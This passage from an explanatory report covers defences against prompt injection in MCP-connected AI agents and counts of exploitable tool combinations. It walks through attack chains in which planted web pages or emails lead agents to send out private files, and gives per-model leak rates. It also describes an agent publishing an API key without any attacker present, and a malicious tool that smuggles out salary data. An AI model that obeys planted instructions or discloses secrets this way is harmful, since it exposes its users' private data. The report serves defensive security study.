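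Costa and colleagues propose two rules for tool calls. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, requires a trusted context. Data may leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader, so the code checks that P ⊆ R, where P is the set of recipients and R is the set of permitted readers. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let tools that send data out run if the call satisfies either rule. A user in a trusted context can then deliberately send a secret to anyone, since no outsider could have prompted the call.

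At the firm, the labels change as follows during an ordinary task.

| Step | Trust label of the context | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The staff member makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the newest issue | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads Marlow Dental's file | Untrusted | The firm's staff and Marlow Dental |

The code allows an email to Marlow Dental because it is a permitted reader. If a planted issue leads the agent to open another client's file, the permitted readers are the staff and that client, so the code blocks an email to the outsider no matter how thoroughly the issue has misled the model. The code would also stop a dishonest client from obtaining another client's contract. Limiting email to addresses in the client files would not prevent this.

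This works only with a list of readers. If the only labels were "public" and "secret", the code would have to refuse both emails, since each takes secret text outside the firm. Even with the rule about readers, a planted issue could lead the agent to send Marlow Dental a misleading message about its own contract. Requiring a trusted context for every email would prevent that, but it would also block the confirmation.

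### Leaks without an attacker

Data can also leak when nobody has planted malicious instructions. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to start a new project by copying a settings file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, which the agent publishes with the project. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

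Both requests came from the user and both tools worked correctly. A toxic flow analysis would not flag this sequence, because it includes no untrusted source. A secrecy label on the key would carry over to the copied file and block its publication, but only if someone had labelled the original and the label survived being saved to disk.

Adam and colleagues' prototype enforces a new policy for each call, using small sandboxes inside the tools. It can hide the settings file from the publishing command while still letting the rest of the project go to GitHub. Its decisions were correct in all six replayed sessions, three harmless and three harmful. However, the researchers supplied the policies and had told the agent whether the file was sensitive.

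In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to reply to unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes may go only to people allowed to read both, which is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. It therefore can't send Marco a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply could go out automatically.

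Errico and colleagues count the helpful agent as a third type of adversary, alongside outsiders who plant text and publishers of malicious servers. They describe an agent that makes valid calls and follows the available policies, but accidentally discloses data through the way it combines tools.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model has the tools and reads only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name without seeing them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits DeepMind's researchers with finding a flaw in this pattern. Planted text can't choose which tools run, but it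 can still make the quarantined model return the wrong email address.

CaMeL addresses this by tracking where each value came from. At the firm, it would work like this.

1. The privileged model turns the staff member's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the newest issue, extracts the client's name, opens that client's file, extracts the contact address and reply time, and sends the email.
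2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, runs these steps and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs to extract something from text.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and keeps track of which values it derived from which others.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against the firm's rules.

The planted issue cannot add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before the agent opened the issue. The issue could still make the quarantined model name a different client. The interpreter would then open that client's file and take the address from it, so the wrong client would get a confirmation but the outsider would get nothing. If the program took the reply address from the issue instead, the check in step 4 would stop the program from sending contract terms there.

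*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, however, report that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30% on that benchmark. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the reduction with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

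Some of this loss comes from planning in advance. If a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs on a to-do list, nobody can write the program until the agent has read the list. The privileged model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full output descriptions to every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the use of Python as a further weakness, because Python's flexible handling of types and errors makes it hard to prove where data can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

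### FIDES hides values from the planner

FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, lets the model keep planning as results arrive. After each tool call, FIDES compares the labels on the result with those on the context. If showing the result to the model would make the context's labels stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES fills in the value, with its labels, when the call runs.

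Sometimes the model needs information from a hidden value. It can reveal the value, which makes the context's labels stricter and restricts later calls, or it can query a quarantined model and limit the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to schedule a meeting if any of three emails requests one. The agent gets only a yes or no, a single bit, which is too small to hold an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details and FIDES passes them directly to the calendar tool.

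The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 36 attacker goals. The table leaves out attacks that the benchmark counted as successful but the researchers rejected after checking them by hand.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Team chat | Average of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
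| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with its rules switched off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with its rules on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The rules stopped every attack even when the agent hid nothing, so the benefit of hiding values is that the agent completes more tasks under the same rules. Costa and colleagues' headline gain of 8% is relative to an agent under those rules. FIDES's completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the hidden values better, and with it FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

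The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field labelled as trusted. A company can't label its fields this way because it doesn't know which ones future attacks will use. FIDES also assumes that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so it isn't designed to stop a poisoned description like the one in the WhatsApp attack.

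An outsider who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about secret data from the order of the calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would require forbidding almost every visible action after the agent has read a secret.

### Successors from 2026

FIDES doesn't give the planning model its rules, so the model often proposes calls that break them. Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, Prudentia, that shows the model the labels and each tool's rules. The model must also justify revealing a hidden value before it does so. If it needs to act on untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text, which makes it trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, for example, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

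With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential call. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8 across all completed tasks) but finished slightly fewer tasks.

Fewer prompts might reduce consent fatigue. But the researchers assume that people will refuse a dangerous call when asked about it, and most of Anthropic's paid testers did not. Carelessly endorsing a text could do more damage than carelessly approving a call, because the agent can then act on everything in the text without asking again.

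Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained planted text. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and wrote the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email to an outside address.

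The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points. The researchers configured no rules about data in any of these tests, so the results measure only the protection gained by fixing the plan in advance.

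Other successors address limits of the earlier designs. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels from one request to the next, so text marked as untrusted is still untrusted when a request days later uses it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a helper agent that has read untrusted text keep calling tools within the limits of its labels, whereas the dual-LLM pattern gives such an agent no tools. *SafeFlow* (2026) passes labels between agents and does not let a model's explanation remove them. It releases a blocked transfer only if a rule-based check shows that the transfer is necessary for the task and the destination is authorised.

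*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) contains the tests closest to a set of MCP servers. It examines malicious code inside a tool, which can make a correct-looking label wrong. In the main example, a tool that reads text from scanned documents receives a salary sheet and secretly keeps a copy. Later, the agent gives it an invoice to send to an outside scanning service that is allowed to see invoices, and the tool adds the salary sheet to the request. The host still treats the call as containing only an invoice, because it bases the label on what it passed to the tool this time. In another attack, one server leaves data for a second server to send out.

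To prevent this, Aun and colleagues run each call in fresh copies of the tool and give each copy only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this method, whereas the defences they compared it with leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Most calls needed a single copy, which took 10 to 49 milliseconds. A company can use the method only for tools on machines it controls, not on servers that someone else operates.

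Labels alone were less effective in *A2M* (2026), a study of attacks in an MCP setting. FIDES-style rules reduced the success rates of three kinds of attack on one model only to between 11% and 23%.

### How labels spread

Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of its context a model used for a given answer, so the host has to assume the model used all of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that this leads to label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

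Suppose the staff member at the firm asks the agent to confirm the ten newest fault reports, each from a different client. After the agent reads the first client's file, the permitted readers are the staff and that client. After it reads the second client's file, only the staff are permitted. From then on, the code refuses every email to a client, including the correct ones. The firm can avoid this by starting a new context for each report, or by hiding the files' contents as FIDES does.

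This spread is also why the agent that hid nothing completed so few team chat tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured false alarms directly. In 140 test cases where data had not passed from the source to the outbound tool, FIDES raised 94 alarms, and the paper's own tracker, which looks for signs that data moved, raised one. The tracker did worse than FIDES on 14 other harmless cases, most likely because the sources covered similar topics. It raised an alarm in all 14, while FIDES did so in nine.

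*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each source contributed to an answer. This would let agents do more, but estimates can be wrong, and information-flow control is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on them.

### Servers without common labels

MCP has no standard for these labels, so Microsoft's researchers put them in a general metadata field that MCP already provides and that other software can ignore. They also worked with GitHub, whose server can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. With these labels, a host can stop an agent from posting publicly after it has read both an outsider's issue and a private repository. Treating everything in a private repository as trusted is risky, though, because a colleague may have copied a stranger's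 text into it.

Microsoft offers a gateway that adds labels for servers without them. For each tool, somebody has to prepare a description of its output format, a function that works out the labels of its results, and a rule for when the agent may call it. A server with 90 tools, about the size of GitHub's, would need 270 of these items, although the gateway has some ready-made rules.

Default labels would save most of that work, but they can be too strict or too permissive. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES treats any tool the developer forgets to label as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If the firm forgot to label its file store, every contract would count as public and the agent could email one to the outsider.

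The cautious alternative in *Information-flow control* is to label as private the results of any tool that requires a login. But the firm's tracker may require a login even though anyone can read its issues. The host would then treat a public fault report as private, and might stop the agent from quoting it in a reply to the person who wrote it.

### Who writes the rules

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who otherwise welcomed the design, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires users to think about such policies, and admits he has trouble with them himself after two decades of work in security.

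The file store probably doesn't contain the firm's rule that a client may read its own contract. Its access list names the employees who can open each file, not the client the file is about. If the host took the permitted readers from that list, it would refuse the legitimate confirmation to Marlow Dental. Someone at the firm has to add a rule that the contact named in a client's file may receive that file's contents, and decide who is allowed to change that contact. Costa and colleagues had a similar problem with email. They treated a message's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although the message might have been shared more widely since.

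A general rule can also be wrong for a particular task. Adam and colleagues point out that publishing a project is fine when its settings file contains only harmless options but a serious mistake when the file contains a key. A rule that blocks all publishing would prevent the leak, but they expect users to switch it off as soon as it gets in their way. They suggest a language model could write a policy for each request. If the model wrote the policy before the agent read anything from outside, a planted issue could not influence it, but the model could still misunderstand what the user wanted to keep private.

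## How common exploitable tool combinations are

Every defence described so far costs something, whether in reviewers' time, interrupted work or tools the agent can no longer use. How much a company should pay depends partly on how often people connect a dangerous combination in the first place. Published figures range from two servers in 1,360 to a "92% probability of exploitation", the phrase in VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

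- the share of published servers with a risky capability, such as reading private files;
- the share of users' set-ups that combine all three of Willison's conditions;
- the share of set-ups that somebody has actually attacked.

Researchers have measured published servers fairly carefully, but there are mostly estimates for agent set-ups and very little evidence on attacks. These need separate counts because a risky server endangers nobody until someone installs it, and an agent that meets all three conditions may run for years without an outsider planting anything where it reads.

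### A census of published servers

The most careful count is in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,360 servers from two online directories and a community list, taking only those that start with a single command so that they could run them. The servers had 12,230 tools, about nine each. The researchers labelled the tools in two stages to identify those that read untrusted content, access private data or send data out.

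1. A language model read the descriptions and input formats of all the tools on a server and proposed labels, with reasons. Three people checked its proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46%.
2. The researchers then had a real host, Cursor, call the flagged tools. Where possible they set out fake secrets and web pages of their own, so that the log would show whether a tool had really read or sent them. A model judged the logs, and three people checked its verdicts.

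Only 1,062 tools passed both stages. The checking took people 214 hours.

| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers | Share of servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted source | 487 | 128 | 9.4% |
| Private data | 406 | 155 | 11.4% |
| Outbound | 190 | 96 | 7.1% |
| At least one of these | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 | 27.2% |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 0.15% |

(The paper's detailed breakdown of servers adds up to 368, not 370, which makes no practical difference.)

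The 27.2% is the share of servers that could supply at least one part of a theft, not the share that an attacker can exploit. An ordinary web search tool is enough to put a server in that group. Only the two servers in the last row could support the whole theft without help from another server or the host.

The count of two is probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers could not easily get, for example because the service required a credit card or a business account. Others needed a database or a desktop program, and some did not run reliably. A tool that doesn't run can't pass the second stage, so the count probably misses many business services, where companies keep their private data. The paper does not report how many of the 4,604 rejected tools lacked the capability and how many failed to run.

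The labels also seem strict for mailboxes. Zhao and colleagues confirmed an untrusted source in only three of the sample's 54 communication and email servers, although anyone can write to an inbox. In the paper's own attack trials, one chain began with a Gmail server and another used one to send data out.

A looser method gives a very different answer. In March 2026 the developers of munio, an open-source scanner, examined 763 servers and reported toxic data flows in about 350 of them, or 46%. The scanner worked mainly from the tools' published input formats. Its example of a toxic flow is a file reader next to a tool that makes web requests, which requires only private data and a way out. Zhao and colleagues found that pair of capabilities in five servers, or 0.4%. The two samples overlap in their sources, so most of the hundredfold gap probably comes from what each team accepted as proof.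 For munio it was enough that a tool's input format would allow the dangerous call. Zhao and colleagues wanted to see the call work. (SCAN-MCP's thousands of reported chains within single servers are a different count again, since those chains need not involve private data.)

Rapid7, a security company, also studied servers that it could run and judged most of them low risk individually. It expects the risk to grow when people combine them, but it doesn't estimate how common risky combinations are.

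### Pynt's estimate for several servers

In July 2025, the security company Pynt (2025) published figures for agents with more than one server. *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, by its chief security scientist, Golan Yosef, examines 281 popular "MCP setups" from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks. It reports that 13% process input from an untrusted source and 72% expose a sensitive capability. It counts the 9% that do both as high risk. Pynt variously calls these 281 items MCPs, set-ups, configurations and plugins, but the later figures make sense only if each is a single server.

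According to Pynt, the risk rises from 9% with one server to 36% with two, 52% with three and 92% with ten. The company's announcement presents the three-server figure as an observation, saying that 52% of such systems "were found to be at high risk". *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the figures estimates and notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula.

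Pynt's own rates are enough for a check. Suppose someone picks n servers at random, each independently of the others. The set is high risk if at least one server takes untrusted input and at least one, possibly the same one, has a sensitive capability. The chance that none takes untrusted input is 0.87ⁿ, and the chance that none has a sensitive capability is 0.28ⁿ. Subtracting both from 1 removes the sets with neither trait twice, so the calculation has to add those back. A single server has neither trait with a probability of 1 − 0.13 − 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.24, which gives

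risk = 1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ.

For three servers this is 1 − 0.659 − 0.022 + 0.014, or about 33%.

| Servers | Pynt's published risk | Random draws at Pynt's rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% |

Pynt's published figures are higher for two or more servers, and for pairs, the way people combine servers cannot fully explain the difference. A pair can be high risk only if it includes a server that takes untrusted input. If 13% of the servers in those pairs take such input, at most 26% of the pairs can include one. For the published figure of 36% to be right, these servers would have to be more common in people's set-ups than in Pynt's sample. That is possible, since web and email tools are popular, but Pynt does not say that it adjusted for this.

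The published values for three, five and ten servers fit a simpler formula, 1 − 0.78ⁿ, which treats each server as carrying a 22% risk by itself. Pynt's 13% and 9% happen to add up to 22%, but adding them would count servers with both traits twice. Yosef may not have used this formula, because it gives 22% for one server and 39% for two, which don't match the other two published values.

Pynt counts writing to disk, running code and calling powerful interfaces as sensitive operations. An outsider's text combined with one of these could do serious damage, much like the destructive toxic flows in Invariant Labs' scheme. But Pynt did not check whether the agent could read private data and then send it somewhere the attacker could see, so its risk figures don't measure data theft. An agent that can run any command can usually steal data too, though.

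These figures also don't measure how often attacks happen. Pynt estimated a 92% chance that ten servers include a risky combination, but VentureBeat's article reported this as a 92% chance of exploitation. Pynt had encouraged that reading by writing that a single server "carries a 9% exploitation risk". Pynt also describes the 9% as fully exploitable without human approval, but whether approval is required depends on the host, not the server. Pynt's first recommendation is to switch on the host's approval prompts.

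Yosef tested the idea on working set-ups. In one, a web scraper fetched a page the attacker had written, a text converter passed it on, and a shell tool ran the commands in it. This shows that such chains can work, but not how many people have one.

### The same calculation for data theft

The census allows a similar calculation for all three conditions. With three labels there are more overlaps to correct for. The calculation subtracts the sets that lack each label, adds back those that lack two, and finally subtracts those that lack all three. Using the census's server breakdown, the chance that n random servers together meet all three conditions is

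1 − 0.907ⁿ − 0.885ⁿ − 0.929ⁿ + 0.795ⁿ + 0.839ⁿ + 0.818ⁿ − 0.729ⁿ.

The bases of the first three powers are the shares of servers that lack an untrusted source, that lack private data and that lack a way to send data out. The bases of the next three are the shares that lack each pair of these, and the base of the last is the share that lacks all three.

This calculation leaves out the host's own tools. If the host can already read files and make web requests, as Cursor can, a single untrusted source is enough to create an exploitable combination, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.906ⁿ.

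| Servers | Servers alone meet all three conditions | Host already reads files and makes web requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 3 | 1% | 26% |
| 5 | 4% | 39% |
| 10 | 21% | 63% |

With three randomly chosen servers, the risk is about 1% by the census's measure, compared with 33% at Pynt's rates. Most of the gap comes from the sensitive capability, which Pynt defined broadly enough to include 72% of its sample. The census required two specific capabilities, access to private data and a way to send data out, and confirmed each in roughly a tenth of servers. For a coding agent with strong built-in tools, the host matters more than how either team labeled the servers, because it may supply two of the conditions before the user installs any servers.

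### Why random draws mislead

People don't pick servers at random from a directory, and use is concentrated on a few of them. Jeremiah Lowin, the creator of FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers, told The Pragmatic Engineer that perhaps ten servers are heavily used, followed by many more that get little use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) found that 67% of 177,436 published tools were for software development, but servers for that kind of work received 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein measured use through downloads for the 3,854 servers that had them, and a download doesn't prove that an agent ever called the tool.

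An invented example shows how concentrated use can make risky combinations more common than a count of published servers suggests. Suppose a directory lists 1,000 servers, but people use only ten. Of these ten, four bring in outsiders' text, three read private data, two can send data out, and one does none of these things. The other 990 do none of them either. Only 0.9% of the published servers have a relevant capability, and three drawn at random from the directory would cover all three capabilities about once in seven million draws. If every user instead picks three of the popular ten at random, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of the 120 possible sets cover all three, or 20% of set-ups.

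People also choose tools that work together, as the software firm did. Zhao and colleagues describe a web page fetcher, a file server and Gmail as a typical configuration for an AI-assisted office, and those three servers meet all the conditions. The researchers list 23.4 million downloads for the fetcher.

Selection can also make random draws overstate the risk from the servers. For example, a programmer may install three servers that all search documentation, which bring in plenty of outside text but no private data. The programmer's coding host may still provide access to private data, though.

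The risky servers in the census are worth taking seriously partly because 82 of them had more than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of developers' interest. A census of public directories misses unpublished servers, however, and Lowin also said that many companies are building these for internal use. Such servers are especially likely to reach private data.

### What scans of real installations count

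Data from users' own machines shows what people install, so researchers don't have to guess. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of the environments it scanned. Of the developers with a server, one in seven (about 7% of all developers) had at least one security finding, and one in twelve (about 4% of all developers) had a finding rated high or critical. The scan covered 4,524 different server configurations, according to Snyk's introduction to the full report, *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026).

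In this summary, a "finding" can be any of several faults, and Snyk does not say how many were toxic flows. Snyk reports 392 confirmed prompt injections in tool descriptions, while the scanner in Kraishan's census of the official registry detected none. The two counts are not directly comparable because they use different units. One poisoned server on 50 machines may produce 50 findings for Snyk, while Kraishan would count it once. Snyk's scanner can also collect descriptions from running servers, including servers outside the registry. Snyk's sample is also biased because it includes early users of its products for securing AI agents, who may have more servers than most developers or take more care with them.

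Pluto Security's *The MCP Debrief* comes closer to measuring the three conditions. The company, which sells tools for finding and controlling AI software, labelled the servers on its customers' machines in the summer of 2026. The percentages below count installations, so a widely installed server counts more than a rarely installed one.

| What the installed server does | Share of installations |
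| --- | --- |
| Sends data off the machine | 97% |
| Takes in text that someone else wrote | 82% |
| Reaches code or data | 31% |

Pluto Security does not report how many installations take in outside text, reach code or data, and send something out, but its other figures put the share between about 10% and 31%, compared with 0.15% of published servers in the census. The share cannot exceed 31% because only 31% of installations reach code or data. Only 18% take in no outside text and only 3% send nothing out, so even if all of these were among the 31%, 31 − 18 − 3 = 10% would still do all three.

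The difference grows when a machine has several servers. In Pluto Security's data, the median machine with MCP has three. If these were three random installations, there would be a 33% chance (0.69³) that none of them reaches code or data. The other two conditions would almost always be present, so about 67% of such machines would meet all three conditions, compared with 1% using the census rates.

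The share of set-ups open to theft lies somewhere between the two figures. Pluto Security's 67% is too high because its broadest label, sending data off the machine, presumably includes search queries to documentation sites, which an attacker has no way to read. The census required a successful test and could not run many business services, so its 1% is too low. This range is too wide to show whether an exposed set-up is unusual or normal.

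The number of servers per person is less uncertain. *MCP Servers Under the Microscope*, by nhi-mgmt-group, summarises a Clutch Security analysis in which about 15% of employees ran MCP servers, with roughly two each. Pluto Security found a median of three, and Snyk found that only the top 1% of developers with MCP have 13 or more. These findings suggest that the figures for two or three servers apply to far more people than the often-quoted 92% for ten.

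Dangerous tool combinations also have to be counted separately for each agent, because a count per machine can mislead. In Snyk's scan, 43% of developers used at least two AI coding environments. If the file store is connected to one host and the email server to another, the two normally don't share a context, so text planted in one host can't direct the other's tools.

Configuration files show which tools are connected together, because each file lists the servers of a particular host. For *We scanned 900 MCP configs on GitHub. 75% had security problems*, Ishchin collected 900 such files from 839 public code repositories. Most of the problems counted in the 75% were servers without a fixed version, which matters for updates but is not evidence about tool combinations. Ishchin was most worried by files that combined several risks, and gives an example with a command shell, access to the whole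 disk and a GitHub token, but did not count such files.

About one file in eleven gave the agent direct access to a command shell. A shell can fetch a web page, read a file and send it elsewhere, so that one entry would meet all three conditions. The rate may be inflated. The most common entry, with 136 appearances, was called "run", and Ishchin took it for a bare shell. Many people start ordinary servers with commands such as "docker run" or "uv run", and a scanner that mistook the second word for the server's name would also list those servers as "run".

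*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of 9,200 server entries from public projects' configuration files, along with descriptions of hundreds of thousands of tools. Someone could now make a proper count by labeling the tools and checking which projects' files meet all three conditions. The paper leaves the question of which servers people configure together to future research. Tounoussi and colleagues could match only 5,975 of the entries to a known server, and have not yet measured how accurate the matches are. Files in public projects also leave out the personal settings where a user might connect an inbox or a bank account, and they don't show whether anyone runs the servers a project has configured.

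As of December 2026, no published study appears to count how many real installations combine all three conditions. Snyk and Pluto Security already hold much of the data needed. To produce a count, they would have to group servers by agent, add the host's built-in tools, and find out who can write to each source. A scan of one machine often can't show who has that write access.

### How many set-ups anyone has attacked

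Even a perfect count of exposed agents would not show how many of them encounter planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata.

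Many of the instructions on these pages had nothing to do with stealing data. Some site owners wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to detect automated visitors, while others tried to improve their reputation in AI-written answers or influence automated hiring. The share of pages with instructions to steal data is therefore probably even smaller.

An agent's chance of meeting an attack can still be far higher than one in 100,000 for each item it reads. Attackers who want a particular company's files can write to its support address or open an issue in its tracker, rather than wait for its agent to find their web page. A search of public web pages can't detect messages in private inboxes, and companies rarely publish them. The incidents of 2026 show that people outside research try such attacks, but nobody can calculate a rate from those incidents without knowing how many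 agents were exposed and how many attempts failed.

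## Whether models still follow planted instructions

An agent that meets all of Willison's conditions and opens an issue containing planted instructions still leaks nothing if its model ignores them. If models always ignored such instructions, the software firm could connect its tracker, file store and email to one agent without profiles, labels or extra prompts. How useful those safeguards are therefore depends partly on how often current models follow planted instructions, and how much an attacker can raise that rate by trying again.

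### Two positions on training

AI laboratories try to make models resist planted instructions, and they put filters around the models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1, an attack on Auto Mode has to get past both the probes that scan tool results and the classifier that checks the agent's calls.

This approach covers any combination of tools, and nobody has to label data or write rules. The agent can keep all its tools, whereas CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of tasks it completes. A company also gets the improvement just by switching to a better model.

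Others recommend assuming that some attacks will succeed and designing systems to limit the damage. OpenAI gives developers this advice in its March 2026 guidance, according to the security vendor Penligent. According to the guidance, effective attacks also increasingly resemble social engineering, which is harder to filter than a crude command to ignore previous instructions.

Language models still receive data through the same channel as instructions, so they are likely to keep following some planted instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, add that no model provider contractually guarantees any level of resistance, so an update could lower it without breaching a contract.

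### Ten chains of popular tools

After their census of published servers, Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents would steal data using tools from the census. They picked ten tools for each of the three capabilities, favouring popular ones. They combined these at random into nine chains that each used more than one server, and built a tenth from a single Microsoft 365 server.

For each chain, the researchers planted instructions in content that the first tool would read, connected the servers to Cursor, and made an ordinary request, such as fetching a web page. They ran each chain ten times and counted a success only if the private data reached the intended recipient. Cursor chose the model and ran every tool call without asking for approval.

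| Source of the planted text | Private data | Way out | Runs that leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch (web page) | Local file | Gmail | 8 of 10 |
| Playwright (web page) | Desktop Commander's settings | Notion | 7 of 10 |
| HAL (web page) | Excel file | Feishu document | 6 of 10 |
| Web Fetcher (web page) | Slack channel history | Campaign in Instantly | 4 of 10 |
| Gmail (incoming email) | Desktop Commander's recent calls | New issue through Mcp-Proxy | 3 of 10 |
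| Microsoft 365 (incoming email) | Microsoft 365 emails | Microsoft 365 email | 3 of 10 |
| GitMCP (web page) | Environment variables | Slack message | 2 of 10 |
| FireCrawl (web page) | Linear projects | Item in monday.com | 2 of 10 |
| Web Research (web page) | Database query | Linear issue | 1 of 10 |
| Bright Data (web page) | Work plan in monday.com | Folder name in a Discogs music collection | 0 of 10 |

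Nine of the ten chains worked at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs leaked data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of related tools work better. The chain that leaked most often combined reading a page, opening a file and sending an email, which go together naturally. The chain that never worked required the agent to copy a work plan into the name of a records folder.

If leaks are more likely between related tools, people are most at risk with the combinations that make an agent most useful. The evidence is only suggestive, though. Nobody rated how related the tools were before the test, and the Microsoft 365 chain leaked only three times even though all three of its tools handled email. Ten runs per chain also leave a lot of room for chance. A chain that leaks a quarter of the time would still show no leaks in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs.

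The 36% describes agents that could act without approval. A user who checked each call might have stopped some of the thefts.

### One chain, several models

The researchers then tested their most successful chain, from web page to file to Gmail, with named models on five hosts: Cursor, Cline, Cherry Studio, Claude Code and Codex. They wrote the planted text in three styles: forceful, polite, and encoded in Base64, which turns ordinary text into an unreadable string. They ran each combination of model, host and style five times. The table adds up the leaks across hosts.

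| Model | Forceful | Polite | Encoded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 12 of 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 53 of 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (not run in Cursor) | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 45 of 60 |

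With Cursor's default setting, which chooses the model automatically, the agent leaked data in 9 of 15 runs, much more often than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The host made a large difference for at least one model: GPT-4.1 leaked in 9 of 15 runs in Codex and only 3 of 60 elsewhere. Most models behaved similarly on every host, although Zhao and colleagues report that all of them did.

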